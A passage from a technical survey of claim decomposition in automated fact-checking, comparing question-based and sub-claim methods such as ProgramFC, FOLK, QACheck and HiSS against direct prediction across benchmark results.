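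The errors are rarely independent in practice, since one misleading passage can cause several wrong answers. Suppose the system gets all three parts wrong on one claim in ten and makes no errors on the rest. It then accepts 90 percent of true claims instead of 72.9 percent. It also rejects every claim with one false part, because whenever it misses that part it wrongly rejects the two true ones. Balanced accuracy rises to 0.95. If the errors never fall on the same claim, the system accepts 70 percent of true claims and rejects 90 percent of claims with one false part, so balanced accuracy drops to 0.80. A direct judge may therefore have to beat a score anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, even though accuracy per part is 90 percent in every case. Answering the questions in separate contexts probably makes errors less correlated, but the answers still come from the same model and often from the same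 evidence.

### Programs and logic clauses

Some claims need more than a list of parts joined by "and". In the system ProgramFC, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, a language model writes a small program for each claim. The model was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and its prompt contained 20 example claims with their programs. One example claim is that James Cameron and the director of Interstellar are both Canadian by birth. Its program has four steps:

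1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed Interstellar, and store the answer.
3. Insert the stored name into "… was born in Canada" and verify that statement.
4. Combine the results of steps 1 and 3 with "and".

FLAN-T5, a general-purpose language model from Google, handles both verification and question answering. The last step combines the results using ordinary logic ("and", "or" and "not"), so it can't introduce an error of its own. Codex writes five different programs for each claim, and the final verdict is the one that most of the programs reach.

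The tests used HoVer, a dataset of claims that require facts from two, three or four Wikipedia articles, and the part of FEVEROUS, another Wikipedia dataset, that needs only sentences as evidence. Both methods received the correct evidence. The scores are macro-F1:

| Claims | FLAN-T5 directly | ProgramFC, one program | ProgramFC, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two articles | 73.69 | 74.10 | 75.65 |
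| HoVer, three articles | 65.66 | 66.13 | 68.48 |
| HoVer, four articles | 58.08 | 65.69 | 66.75 |
| FEVEROUS, sentences | 90.81 | 91.77 | 92.69 |

The paper reports relative improvements of 14.9 percent on four-article claims and 6.0 percent on average, or 8.7 and 3.8 points. On two- and three-article claims, a single program gained less than half a point, so most of the improvement there came from the vote, which the direct method did not have. On four-article claims, the improvement came from the program itself.

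Pan, Wu and colleagues also had people examine 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong, 100 each for two-, three- and four-article claims. On two-article claims, 71 percent of the failures had a correct program but a wrong answer or judgment at some step. On four-article claims, 77 percent came from errors in the program itself. One claim was that Emery, a ghost town, lies near the city that is close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up some city near Emery and checked whether that city was near the one by the turnpike, when it should have checked Emery itself. The program generator also did poorly on claims whose steps are only implied, such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires comparing two dates that the claim never mentions.

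Wang and Shu's system, FOLK, looks similar but leaves the logic to the language model. GPT-3.5 first translates the claim into predicates, which are short logical statements. One test claim was that Lubabalo Kondlo took silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, an event inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. FOLK turns this into one predicate about the medal and one about the inauguration, writes a question for each, and takes the answers from a Google search. The search results confirm the medal but date the inauguration to December 2011. GPT-3.5 then marks the first predicate true and the second false, and concludes that the claim is not supported.

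Because a model carries out this last step, it can make mistakes that a program can't. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 reaches the right verdict, but its final explanation gives the inauguration date as December 2012, although the answer it had just used was December 2011.

FOLK had the highest macro-F1 on six of seven tasks. On four-article HoVer claims, it scored 60.4 and direct prediction scored 55.9, but direct prediction used no evidence. A second experiment is more informative about aggregation. Wang and Shu added FOLK's search-based answers to two other prompts, chain of thought and Self-Ask (which has the model pose and answer follow-up questions), and had the model produce a verdict with each. The Self-Ask prompt also included FOLK's questions.

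| Final step, using FOLK's answers | Two articles | Three articles | Four articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 57.8 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| Self-Ask | 62.0 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| FOLK's predicates | 66.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 |

When Self-Ask and FOLK used the same questions and answers, the gap between them grew from 4 points to more than 17. FOLK's answers weren't generally better. On three- and four-article claims, both other prompts did worse with FOLK's answers than with their own. The predicates apparently helped GPT-3.5 keep track of what each answer was supposed to establish. The test sets had only about 100 claims each, so the 4-point gap could be chance, but the 17-point gap probably isn't.

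### Letting a language model decide

A counting rule often cannot turn the answers to open questions into a verdict. *QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the claim that sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea. The two questions are how deep the Black Sea is and how far sunlight penetrates water. Neither answer is a "yes" or a "no", and neither supports or refutes the claim alone, so reaching a verdict requires comparing the two depths.

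QACheck works in a loop built mainly on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. One prompt checks whether the information so far is enough to decide the claim. If it isn't, another prompt generates the next question, a third step answers it, and a validator discards the question-answer pair if it adds nothing useful. By default, the answers come from what the model learned in training. The loop ends when the information is sufficient or after five rounds. A final prompt, called the reasoner, then uses the collected pairs to label the claim true or false.

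In *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, Zhang and Gao (2023) used hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS), giving GPT-3.5 four worked examples. The model splits the claim into sub-claims, then generates and answers questions about each in turn. Before each answer, it outputs whether it is confident, and if it isn't, the system runs a Google search and inserts the result. Finally, the model completes a sentence with one of the permitted labels. HiSS has no rule for combining the sub-claims, so it can use graded labels such as "half true" that a plain conjunction can't produce.

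The table compares one result for each of the four systems with direct prediction, as their own papers reported them:

| System | Final step | Test | Direct F1 | System F1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | Logic, then a vote | HoVer, four articles | 58.1 | 66.8 | Same for both |
| FOLK | Model evaluates a conjunction | HoVer, four articles | 55.9 | 60.4 | Direct method had none |
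| HiSS | Model picks a label | RAWFC, claims from Snopes | 48.5 | 53.9 | Direct method had none |
| QACheck | Model reads the pairs | HoVer, four articles | 49.7 | 52.4 | Memory only for both |

These gains come from 2022 and 2023 models and overstate the case for decomposition. HiSS also raised the score on LIAR, a dataset with PolitiFact's six labels, from 27.0 to 37.5. On RAWFC, however, it scored only 49.8 without search, so most of its 5.4-point gain there depended on search. Pan, Lu and colleagues write that QACheck beats using InstructGPT directly, but their table shows this only for claims that draw on three or four articles. QACheck scored 55.7 on two-article claims, against 56.5 for InstructGPT, and 59.5 on FEVEROUS, against 60.1. The four papers used different models and evidence, so the later re-test by Roy Dipta and colleagues, which ran all four systems on one model, is a better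 basis for comparing them.

HiSS's remaining errors suggest that turning answers into a verdict is hard. Zhang and Gao examined 40 wrong verdicts from each of several methods. With ordinary chain of thought, the reasoning omitted a necessary point in 60 percent of cases and included an invented fact in 43 percent. For HiSS the figures were 13 and 5 percent, so more than 80 percent of its wrong verdicts showed neither fault. Some of those errors may have come from choosing between "false", "half" and "true" after the questions had been answered.

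More direct evidence comes from Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*. Their system first looks for an existing fact-check and, if there is none, writes questions and searches the web for answers. The model that gives the verdict reads every relevant question-answer pair. It also reads summaries of pages that were relevant but answered none of the questions, and a note for each question that the search couldn't answer. On 500 AVeriTeC claims, they tried different models for the verdict within the same system:

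| Verdict model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on AVeriTeC | 62.6% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 28.0% |

Fine-tuning a small model for this one step more than doubled its accuracy. GPT-4o scored 53.2 percent when it judged the claims from memory, and did worse when it was given the collected evidence. Putta and colleagues don't break the errors down by label. Perhaps the untuned models answered "not enough evidence" whenever the question-answer pairs left a gap, while the fine-tuned model had learned how often each label is correct. If so, part of its advantage is specific to the dataset and might not carry over to claims from elsewhere.

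A model that reads the claim and evidence along with the answers can also discount a bad answer, which a strict rule can't do. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, the language model Qwen3-14B read each claim with its sub-claims, a label for each sub-claim, and evidence that people had selected for each sub-claim. The macro-F1 of its verdicts was 0.627 with correct labels, 0.596 with Qwen's own predicted labels, and 0.584 with labels from a graph neural network. The network's labels were 11 points worse than Qwen's in macro-F1, but the resulting verdicts were only about one point worse.

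The paper's explanation is that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. The network labelled 35 percent of the sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16 percent for Qwen, and a missing label may mislead the final step less than a wrong one. This is plausible, but the network-based score varied too much across runs (a standard deviation of 0.12) for the experiment to settle the question. The paper leaves a comparison between language-model aggregation and logical rules to future work.

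### Verdicts from the answers alone

An older study, *Explainable Fact-checking through Question Answering* (Yang, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues, 2021), makes a small comparison of that sort and also shows how much worse the final step performs without the evidence. Its method generates questions from each claim and answers each question twice, once from the claim and once from the evidence. If the claim is that Lee MacPhail died at 92, and the evidence is that he was 95, the question about his age gives the pair "92" and "95". The final step compares such pairs and outputs "supports" or "refutes".

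The experiments used Fool-Me-Twice, a dataset of nearly 13,000 claims that players of an online game wrote to deceive each other. Every method used the correct evidence except one, which used only the claim.

| What the final step uses | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim only, trained model | 61.6% |
| Word overlap between paired answers, averaged | 63.8% |
| Answer pairs only, trained model | 72.6% |
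| Answer pairs, weighted by claim and questions, trained model | 73.4% |
| Claim and full evidence, trained model | 74.6% |

A trained model scored only two points lower when given the answer pairs instead of the claim and evidence, little more than the variation between runs. Averaging the word overlap scored almost eleven points lower. The MacPhail claim shows why a fixed rule did so badly. When the question was where he died, the answer from the claim was "at his home" and the answer from the evidence was "Delray Beach, Florida". Both are right, but they share no words, so the rule counts them as a mismatch. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by letting the model learn a weight for each question. One question about his age received 21 percent of the total weight, and each question about the place received 4 percent.

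The two-point loss is probably a best case, because the claims were short, the evidence was already selected, and the questions came only from the claim's wording. Even under these conditions, a final step that receives only the question-answer pairs cannot detect a wrong answer. In another example, the evidence describes a man named Weber as the eldest of three children. When the question was how many siblings he had, the answering model copied "three" from the text instead of answering two. The final step would then reject a true claim that he had two siblings and accept a false claim that he had three. A model that also received the evidence could catch the mistake.

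Short answers can be correct and still omit information needed to choose the label. The three "no" answers about the Pelosi claim leave out her husband's options and Biden's actual directive, so a final step that is given only those answers has no basis for choosing "mostly false" over "pants on fire". Longer answers would keep some of this information.

Roy Dipta and colleagues use the restriction to test whether the questions cover enough. During training, a judge model reads the claim and the answers but not the document, and the system gets a reward if the judge reaches the right verdict. If the judge can't, the questions or the answers left something out. When the system checks a new claim, however, the model that writes the verdict has the whole document in its context. It can use the document to correct a bad answer, but it can also ignore the answers and judge the claim directly.

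## Does decomposition beat direct prediction when both see the same evidence?

Decomposition usually doesn't beat direct prediction on a small model without special training. The most useful comparison comes from Roy Dipta and colleagues, who tested direct prediction, chain of thought and eight decomposition methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 language model with seven billion parameters. For each claim, the model received the same evidence under all ten methods and had to choose between "supported" and "refuted".

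### Ten methods on one model

Five of the eight decomposition methods (HiSS, FOLK, ProgramFC, QACheck and Self-Ask) appeared above. The sixth, Decomposed Prompting, is a general method that breaks a problem into simpler tasks and gives each its own prompt. The other two grew out of the work on ClaimDecomp. The later one, Chen-2024, is not strictly untrained, because its question writer learned from existing decompositions. Scores are balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing gets 50.

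| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| Chain of thought | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| Decomposed Prompting | 81.9 | 55.3 | 76.2 |
| HiSS | 81.1 | 58.3 | 75.7 |
| Self-Ask | 80.2 | 56.9 | 77.1 |
| FOLK | 80.0 | 53.8 | 75.6 |
| QACheck | 79.3 | 52.8 | 68.9 |
| Chen-2024 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| ProgramFC | 77.3 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
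| ClaimDecomp | 75.2 | 52.1 | 71.6 |

Six of the nine benchmarks in the first column use Wikipedia (FEVER, HoVer, FEVEROUS, WiCE, Ex-FEVER and Fool-Me-Twice). The other three are ClaimDecomp, which covers political claims, and PubHealth and PubMedClaim, which cover health and biomedical claims.

Direct prediction won 63 of 72 comparisons with decomposition (eight methods on nine benchmarks), tied one and lost eight. Its losses were on three of the nine benchmarks, with four on WiCE, two on PubHealth and two on ClaimDecomp. The decomposition methods also performed inconsistently across benchmarks. QACheck, for example, scored 91.0 on PubHealth against 84.2 for direct prediction, but 65.4 on Ex-FEVER against 82.7.

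The amount of accuracy that decomposition loses varies widely by method. Decomposed Prompting, the best of the eight methods, averages 1.8 points below direct prediction, a loss many users would accept for a trace they can read. All eight together average 4.5 points below. On their project page, Roy Dipta and colleagues also report a micro average, which normally gives equal weight to each claim instead of each benchmark. By that measure, direct prediction scores 82.0, and HiSS replaces Decomposed Prompting as the best decomposition method with 80.7.

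The result on HoVer is the most surprising, because its claims need facts from several articles and decomposition ought to help. In its original tests, ProgramFC beat direct prediction by 8.7 points on HoVer claims that draw on four articles. Here it scored 65.9 on HoVer, and direct prediction scored 71.0. This doesn't quite contradict the older result, because Roy Dipta and colleagues give one score for the whole of HoVer, which could hide an advantage on the hardest claims, and ProgramFC's programs now came from a small Qwen model instead of Codex. But it suggests that the original gain doesn't carry over easily to another model.

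### Long evidence and several steps

CoverBench is the only benchmark on which decomposition clearly looks better than direct prediction. Its claims come with long evidence, sometimes in tables, and take several steps to check. One claim is that three of the five golfers who earned the most on the PGA Tour in 2001 were American. The evidence lists the five with their countries, and four of them are American. Nothing in the table explicitly contradicts the claim, so a model has to count the Americans.

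Direct prediction scored 52.5 on these claims, hardly better than guessing. Seven of the eight decomposition methods did better, and the best of them, HiSS, scored 58.3, but chain of thought scored 59.7. The results were similar on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which most claims are sentences written by language models. Four decomposition methods beat direct prediction there, and none beat chain of thought, though Self-Ask came within a tenth of a point.

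On the two benchmarks where decomposition helped, free-form reasoning helped at least as much. The simplest explanation is that the model benefits from writing something down before it answers, and that it matters little whether it writes questions and answers or ordinary prose. A study that compares decomposition only with direct prediction can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of written reasoning in general. Even the best CoverBench score here is less than 10 points above guessing, so the model is too unreliable for such claims with any of these methods.

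### Does the answer change with larger models?

It may. Roy Dipta and colleagues also report the best untrained method at five model sizes:

| Model | Best untrained method | Average of nine benchmarks | Average of CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Direct prediction | 79.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Direct prediction | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Decomposed Prompting | 85.5 | 70.3 |
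| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Decomposed Prompting | 86.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Self-Ask | 86.8 | 73.8 |

At 3 billion parameters, the best decomposition method was QACheck, which scored 75.1 on the nine benchmarks and 59.8 on the other two. Direct prediction led on the nine benchmarks by 4.1 points at 3 billion parameters and by 1.8 at 7 billion, but a decomposition method led at 14 billion. This may be because larger models write better questions and make fewer mistakes in answering them.

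The paper doesn't report direct-prediction scores for the three largest models, so decomposition could be ahead by five points or by a tenth of a point. The description of the experiments also leaves some doubt about whether direct prediction was included in the comparison at these sizes, since it mentions the other models only as "base model decompositions".

Choosing the best of the ten candidates also favors decomposition, because eight of them are decomposition methods. If all ten were equally good, one of those eight would still come first about four times out of five. A fairer test would be to pick one decomposition method in advance and compare it with direct prediction at every size.

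The FEVER scores are a further reason for caution, because larger models that decomposed claims did slightly worse than a small model that predicted verdicts directly. Direct prediction with the 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.5. Decomposed Prompting scored 71.1 with 14 billion parameters and 68.6 with 32 billion, and Self-Ask with GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.9. Most FEVER claims are short statements of a single fact, which leave little to decompose. Even if decomposition does better on average for larger models, it may well do worse on claims like these.

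### How far to trust the comparison

Roy Dipta and colleagues ran their own versions of methods that other teams had built for other models, in some cases with access to a search engine. They had no obvious reason to favour direct prediction, because they aimed to beat all ten methods with their own system. But a verdict-only prompt is easy to move to a new model, while a method with several stages can fail at any of them if the new model formats its output slightly differently. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each method transferred to the new model.

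The comparison used only two verdicts, "supported" and "refuted", and converted datasets with more labels to these two. Questions might be most useful for claims that the evidence only partly covers, because an answer of "unknown" shows which part is missing. With two labels, a system gets no credit for detecting that gap, so the comparison doesn't test whether decomposition makes a checker better at giving the verdict "not enough evidence".

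The ClaimDecomp scores are too high to be informative. Direct prediction scored 94.9, and the best methods with the 14-billion-parameter model, the 32-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1-mini all scored exactly 100. PolitiFact's journalists spent hours on these political claims, so a perfect score probably means the supplied evidence more or less states the verdict. The test set also seems small, because the same few values (97.3, 98.6 and 100.0) recur, as they would if the scores differed by only one or two claims. Excluding ClaimDecomp changes the overall result little, raising direct prediction's lead over Decomposed Prompting from 1.8 points to 2.0.

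Errors in the benchmarks are a bigger worry. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including HoVer, CoverBench and the parts of LLM-AggreFact. Of these, 117 had the wrong label and another 159 were ambiguous, together about 16 percent. In one ambiguous case, a document about football used the name "United" and the claim used "Red Devils", so the right label depends on whether the checker may use the fact that both names mean Manchester United.

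When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, every model's macro-F1 rose, but by different amounts. A Llama model trained to reason gained 12.0 points, while MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, gained 7.8 and fell from second place to fifth. These changes shifted the gap between the two models by about 4 points, more than twice direct prediction's lead over Decomposed Prompting. The procedure somewhat favours general language models, because people inspected an example only if at least one such model had disagreed with its label. But a lead of one or two points on uncorrected benchmarks isn't strong evidence for either side. There is better evidence in the fact that most of the eight methods trail direct prediction by more than that on most of the benchmarks.

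### Splitting claims into statements

Tests of sub-claim decomposition support the same conclusion. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built the original LLM-AggreFact from ten datasets of claims paired with documents. In nine of the datasets, they split each claim into two to four statements, checked every statement against the document, and combined the results with the all-parts rule. They left the tenth unsplit because its claims were already single statements.

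Splitting claims into separate statements raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3 to 75.6 and the cost of checking about 13,000 claims from $107 to $212. Of seven smaller specialised checkers, four improved by 0.1 to 1.2 points and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3. The best of the seven, a 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck, fell from 74.7 to 73.3. Because splitting takes two to four times as much time and money, depending on the dataset, Tang and colleagues recommend against it until someone shows that it clearly improves accuracy, except for finding evidence, where separate statements may still be useful.

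The formula for that rule helps explain why GPT-4 gained so little. With three statements per claim and independent errors, a checker needs about 85 percent accuracy on each statement to reach a balanced accuracy of 75.6 on whole claims. If those assumptions are roughly right, GPT-4 was considerably more accurate on single statements than on whole claims, but combining its judgments under the rule lost nearly all of that gain.

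Huang repeated the experiment with the same benchmark, rule and seven specialised checkers, but split the claims with a small model trained for the purpose. All seven checkers did worse than they had on whole claims, by 0.1 to 6.6 points, and the best MiniCheck model fell to 72.4. Huang blames the rule, because splitting produces minor statements that are hard to verify. But the quality of the statements evidently matters too, because four of the same checkers had improved slightly under the same rule when GPT-4 split the claims.

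The two results are not independent, because Huang took the scores for whole claims and for GPT-4's statements from Tang and colleagues. Both papers test only the strictest way to combine answers, and neither breaks claims into questions. They do show that making a claim shorter doesn't by itself make a checker more accurate.

### When does written reasoning help?

If much of decomposition's benefit comes from reasoning in writing, research on chain of thought should indicate where to expect it. In the largest study, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are from 2024 or earlier.

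| Kind of task | Effect of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, which a program could solve | +14.2 points on average |
| Mathematics | +12.3 points |
| Logic | +6.9 points |
| Everything else | 56.1 without, 56.8 with |

Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95 percent of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence, chain of thought made no difference overall. They left out decomposed prompting, so their figures apply only to free-form reasoning.

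The Qwen results fit this pattern well. On the nine benchmarks, where comparing a sentence with a passage is mostly reading, chain of thought scored 0.4 points below direct prediction. On CoverBench, where tasks such as counting the Americans in a table are closer to arithmetic, chain of thought scored 7.2 points above direct prediction. Written reasoning apparently helps when the model has to work something out from the parts of a claim, such as a count, a difference or an order of events, but not when the claim simply has several parts.

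Sprague and colleagues also point out that chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would give direct prediction the same amount, for example by asking several times with different prompts and combining the answers. The same objection applies to decomposition, which often uses even more computation than chain of thought. In the Qwen comparison, direct prediction did better without the extra computation.

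Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and written reasoning does seem to help these models with verification. Seo and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions of them trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On the corrected examples, with the evidence supplied, macro-F1 rose from 78.1 to 81.7 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and from 81.2 to 82.9 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The prompt seems to have led the ordinary models to write explanations too, so the study probably compares trained reasoning with untrained reasoning. The extra training may also have improved the models in other ways.

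Besides reasoning, worked examples also helped. With plain instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 86.0 and 85.4. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, all but one of the twelve general models improved, and o1 scored highest. Adding examples is an easy way to strengthen direct prediction, so a study that leaves them out may be comparing decomposition with a weak baseline.

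Training seems to matter most for very small models, which apparently have to learn how to reason about evidence before reasoning helps them. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short, structured rationale before its verdict. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, but only 57.5 without the reasoning step. Telling the untrained model to think step by step made it less accurate than when it answered directly.

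The gap of more than 20 points probably exaggerates what the rationale contributes. The MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters writes no rationale and scored 74.7 on the original version of the benchmark, so a small direct classifier with suitable training data can evidently do far better than 57.5. Rao and colleagues also report that their model beats the MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters, which scored 77.4 in their tests. Roy Dipta and colleagues measured 80.3 for that same MiniCheck model on LLM-AggreFact, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little here.

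More reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) measured how well models state and verify facts, which seems to test knowledge more than reading evidence. Raising the largest GPT 5.4 model's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its score on correct facts from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered its score on incorrect ones from 0.64 to 0.61. The average of the two rose by about two points, mostly because the model agreed more often. An average score can therefore hide a tendency to agree more after reasoning, which is a serious fault in a fact-checker. With more reasoning, the two smaller GPT 5.4 models scored below chance on incorrect facts, while the largest Gemini 3 model improved slightly on both correct and incorrect facts.

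### Prescribed questions for models that already reason

A current reasoning model may break a claim into questions without being told to. Whether prescribing the questions still helps such a model is separate from whether reasoning helps. The Qwen comparison can't settle this because Roy Dipta and colleagues used an ordinary instruction-following model. They chose it over a reasoning model because it follows custom output formats more easily.

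In the closest test, models answered questions from memory, with no evidence and no claim to check. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, used 1,433 questions that need several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They prepared subquestions for each one, in this case asking for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these. They checked all the subquestions by hand so that a bad decomposition couldn't cause a wrong answer.

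Nine models were tested under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the original question. In the second, it received the full list of subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call. The table gives unweighted averages over the six datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Original question only | Change with subquestions in one context | Change with separate calls |
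|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The subquestions helped the smaller models a great deal and did almost nothing for the two strongest. Answering the subquestions in separate calls made the three frontier models worse in 16 of 18 comparisons. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models have already learned the necessary chains of reasoning, so imposing a structure adds nothing and sometimes interferes. Separate calls may hurt because the final question is missing from the model's input, so the model can't use it to detect an early answer that makes no sense.

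Model size may not be the only reason the smaller models gained more from decomposition. GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort, so it reasoned before giving even its "direct" answers, while the smaller models were asked to answer in one step. Part of their gain could come from writing out any steps at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that switching on GPT-5's reasoning raised its accuracy by 50.3 percent on FRAMES, one of the datasets that Madhwal and colleagues used. On their selection of FRAMES questions, giving GPT-5.1 the correct subquestions on top of its reasoning lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points. The two studies used different versions of the model, but together they suggest that reasoning and prescribed questions help in much the same way, and that a model which has one gains little from the other.

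The smaller models' gains seem to conflict with the Qwen fact-checking results, in which decomposition hurt small models most. Two differences in setup may explain this. Madhwal and colleagues gave their models correct questions, while most of the fact-checking methods have the model write its own. They also tested recall, where a subquestion can help a model retrieve a fact it would otherwise miss. That help is less necessary in fact-checking when the model is given the evidence.

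Subquestions can help catch errors even when they don't raise accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues had each model answer both directly and through the subquestions, and output "I don't know" whenever the two answers disagreed. This detected wrong direct answers better than standard uncertainty measures, and needed no training or search. A fact-checker could do the same, but would have to run both methods on every claim.

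No published fact-checking test seems to give a current frontier reasoning model the same evidence with and without prescribed questions. *Beyond Verdicts* comes closest with supplied evidence, but the more detailed prompt that helped GPT-5 contained fact-checking instructions, not subquestions. Qwen3-32B also did better with that prompt, and labelled 77 percent of the claims as incorrect when it read selected passages. These results suggest that a reasoning model doesn't necessarily check a claim as well as it can without instructions, but all the claims in the test were false, so instructions that merely made the models more suspicious would have raised the scores just as much.

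*If We May De-Presuppose* reports that decomposing claims into questions without presuppositions improved verification, made verdicts less sensitive to prompt wording, and limited overthinking. For example, given the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, a model might search only for a Bollywood winner that year without first checking whether any Oscars were awarded (the first ceremony was in 1929). A strong reasoning model may well check this unprompted. Testing whether the prescribed questions add anything would require running the same model on the same claims and evidence, with the questions and with free reasoning of equal length, and comparing the verdicts.

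## Why do studies disagree about the benefit?

Studies of decomposition reach opposite conclusions largely because they test it under different conditions. The effect depends on how much a claim contains, how well the judging model handles the claim undivided, how finely the claim is split, and whether each part comes with the right evidence. The choice of metric can also make a small gain look large. Most of the research on these conditions tests sub-claim decomposition, so it applies only indirectly to question-answer decomposition.

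### The same texts with three judges

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) varied the splitting method, the judge and the length of the text within one pipeline, using models from 2024 or earlier. They took single claims from WiCE and ClaimDecomp, and longer chatbot answers from the FELM and BingChat datasets. The BingChat answers averaged 352 tokens, about ten times the length of the claims.

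GPT-4o-mini split each text with one of three published prompts. The FactScore prompt is meant to produce the smallest possible facts, the VeriScore prompt only checkable statements, and the WiCE prompt individual facts. The system searched for evidence on each statement, and a judge scored each statement from 0 to 1. A text counted as supported if the harmonic mean of its statements' scores was above 0.5. One very low score pulls this mean down sharply. For comparison, the same judges scored each text as a whole, against evidence found by searching with the full text. Both methods included a search, so the results measure the combined effect of searching and judging.

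The table shows balanced accuracy, with the lowest and highest result of the three splitting prompts:

| Judge | WiCE | ClaimDecomp | FELM | BingChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, whole text | 54.8 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| AlignScore, split | 52.2–56.9 | 53.9–56.5 | 51.0–56.1 | 51.8–54.6 |
| MiniCheck, whole text | 80.0 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| MiniCheck, split | 71.1–76.8 | 56.7–59.3 | 56.3–59.0 | 50.5–56.9 |
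| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | not tested | 58.4 | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, split | not tested | 58.1–59.4 | 57.9–67.3 | 49.6–55.9 |

Splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest judge, in 11 of 12 comparisons. It helped MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. These counts fit Hu and colleagues' conclusion that splitting tends to help weak judges and hurt strong ones. But AlignScore never got above 57 percent, so its gains are of little practical use. The results also depended heavily on the splitting prompt. With GPT-4o-mini on FELM, the VeriScore prompt raised performance by 2 points, while the FactScore prompt lowered it by more than 7.

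A study that reported only F1 for the "supported" label would have found much larger gains than one that reported balanced accuracy. On BingChat, the FactScore prompt raised AlignScore's F1 from 1 to 49 but its balanced accuracy by less than 3 points. AlignScore had rejected almost every whole answer, and after splitting it accepted many more, both supported and unsupported. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, accepted 84 percent of the supported answers when it read them whole but only 17 percent after the FactScore prompt had split them into an average of 58 statements each. Splitting can therefore change how readily a judge accepts a text without making it much better at telling supported texts from unsupported ones.

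### What goes wrong in the split

Hu and colleagues examined cases that the judge got right on the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

| Error | Original text | What the split did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of Macron | Kept the cancelled visas but dropped the reason |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | Produced "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't say which bacterium |
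| Over-decomposition | A chatbot's answer about the Su-57 fighter jet | Produced many trivial statements, including "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund | Produced statements that they did not |

The last error is the most dangerous because all the new statements are true even though the original claim is false, so a perfect judge would call the claim supported.

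GPT-4o then checked all four datasets for these errors, and agreed with human reviewers on 83 of 100 sampled splits. The FactScore prompt mostly split too much, while the VeriScore prompt more often left out context. These faults are opposites, so fixing one can easily cause the other.

Correcting the errors helped. When a model reviewed and rewrote the FactScore splits, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on FELM and from 49.9 to 56.7 on BingChat, but by only half a point on ClaimDecomp. Rewriting the VeriScore splits raised accuracy by about a point or less on all three datasets. The reviewing model could also return a text whole if it judged that no splitting was needed, so part of the improvement may have come from decomposing less.

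### Accuracy gained, noise added

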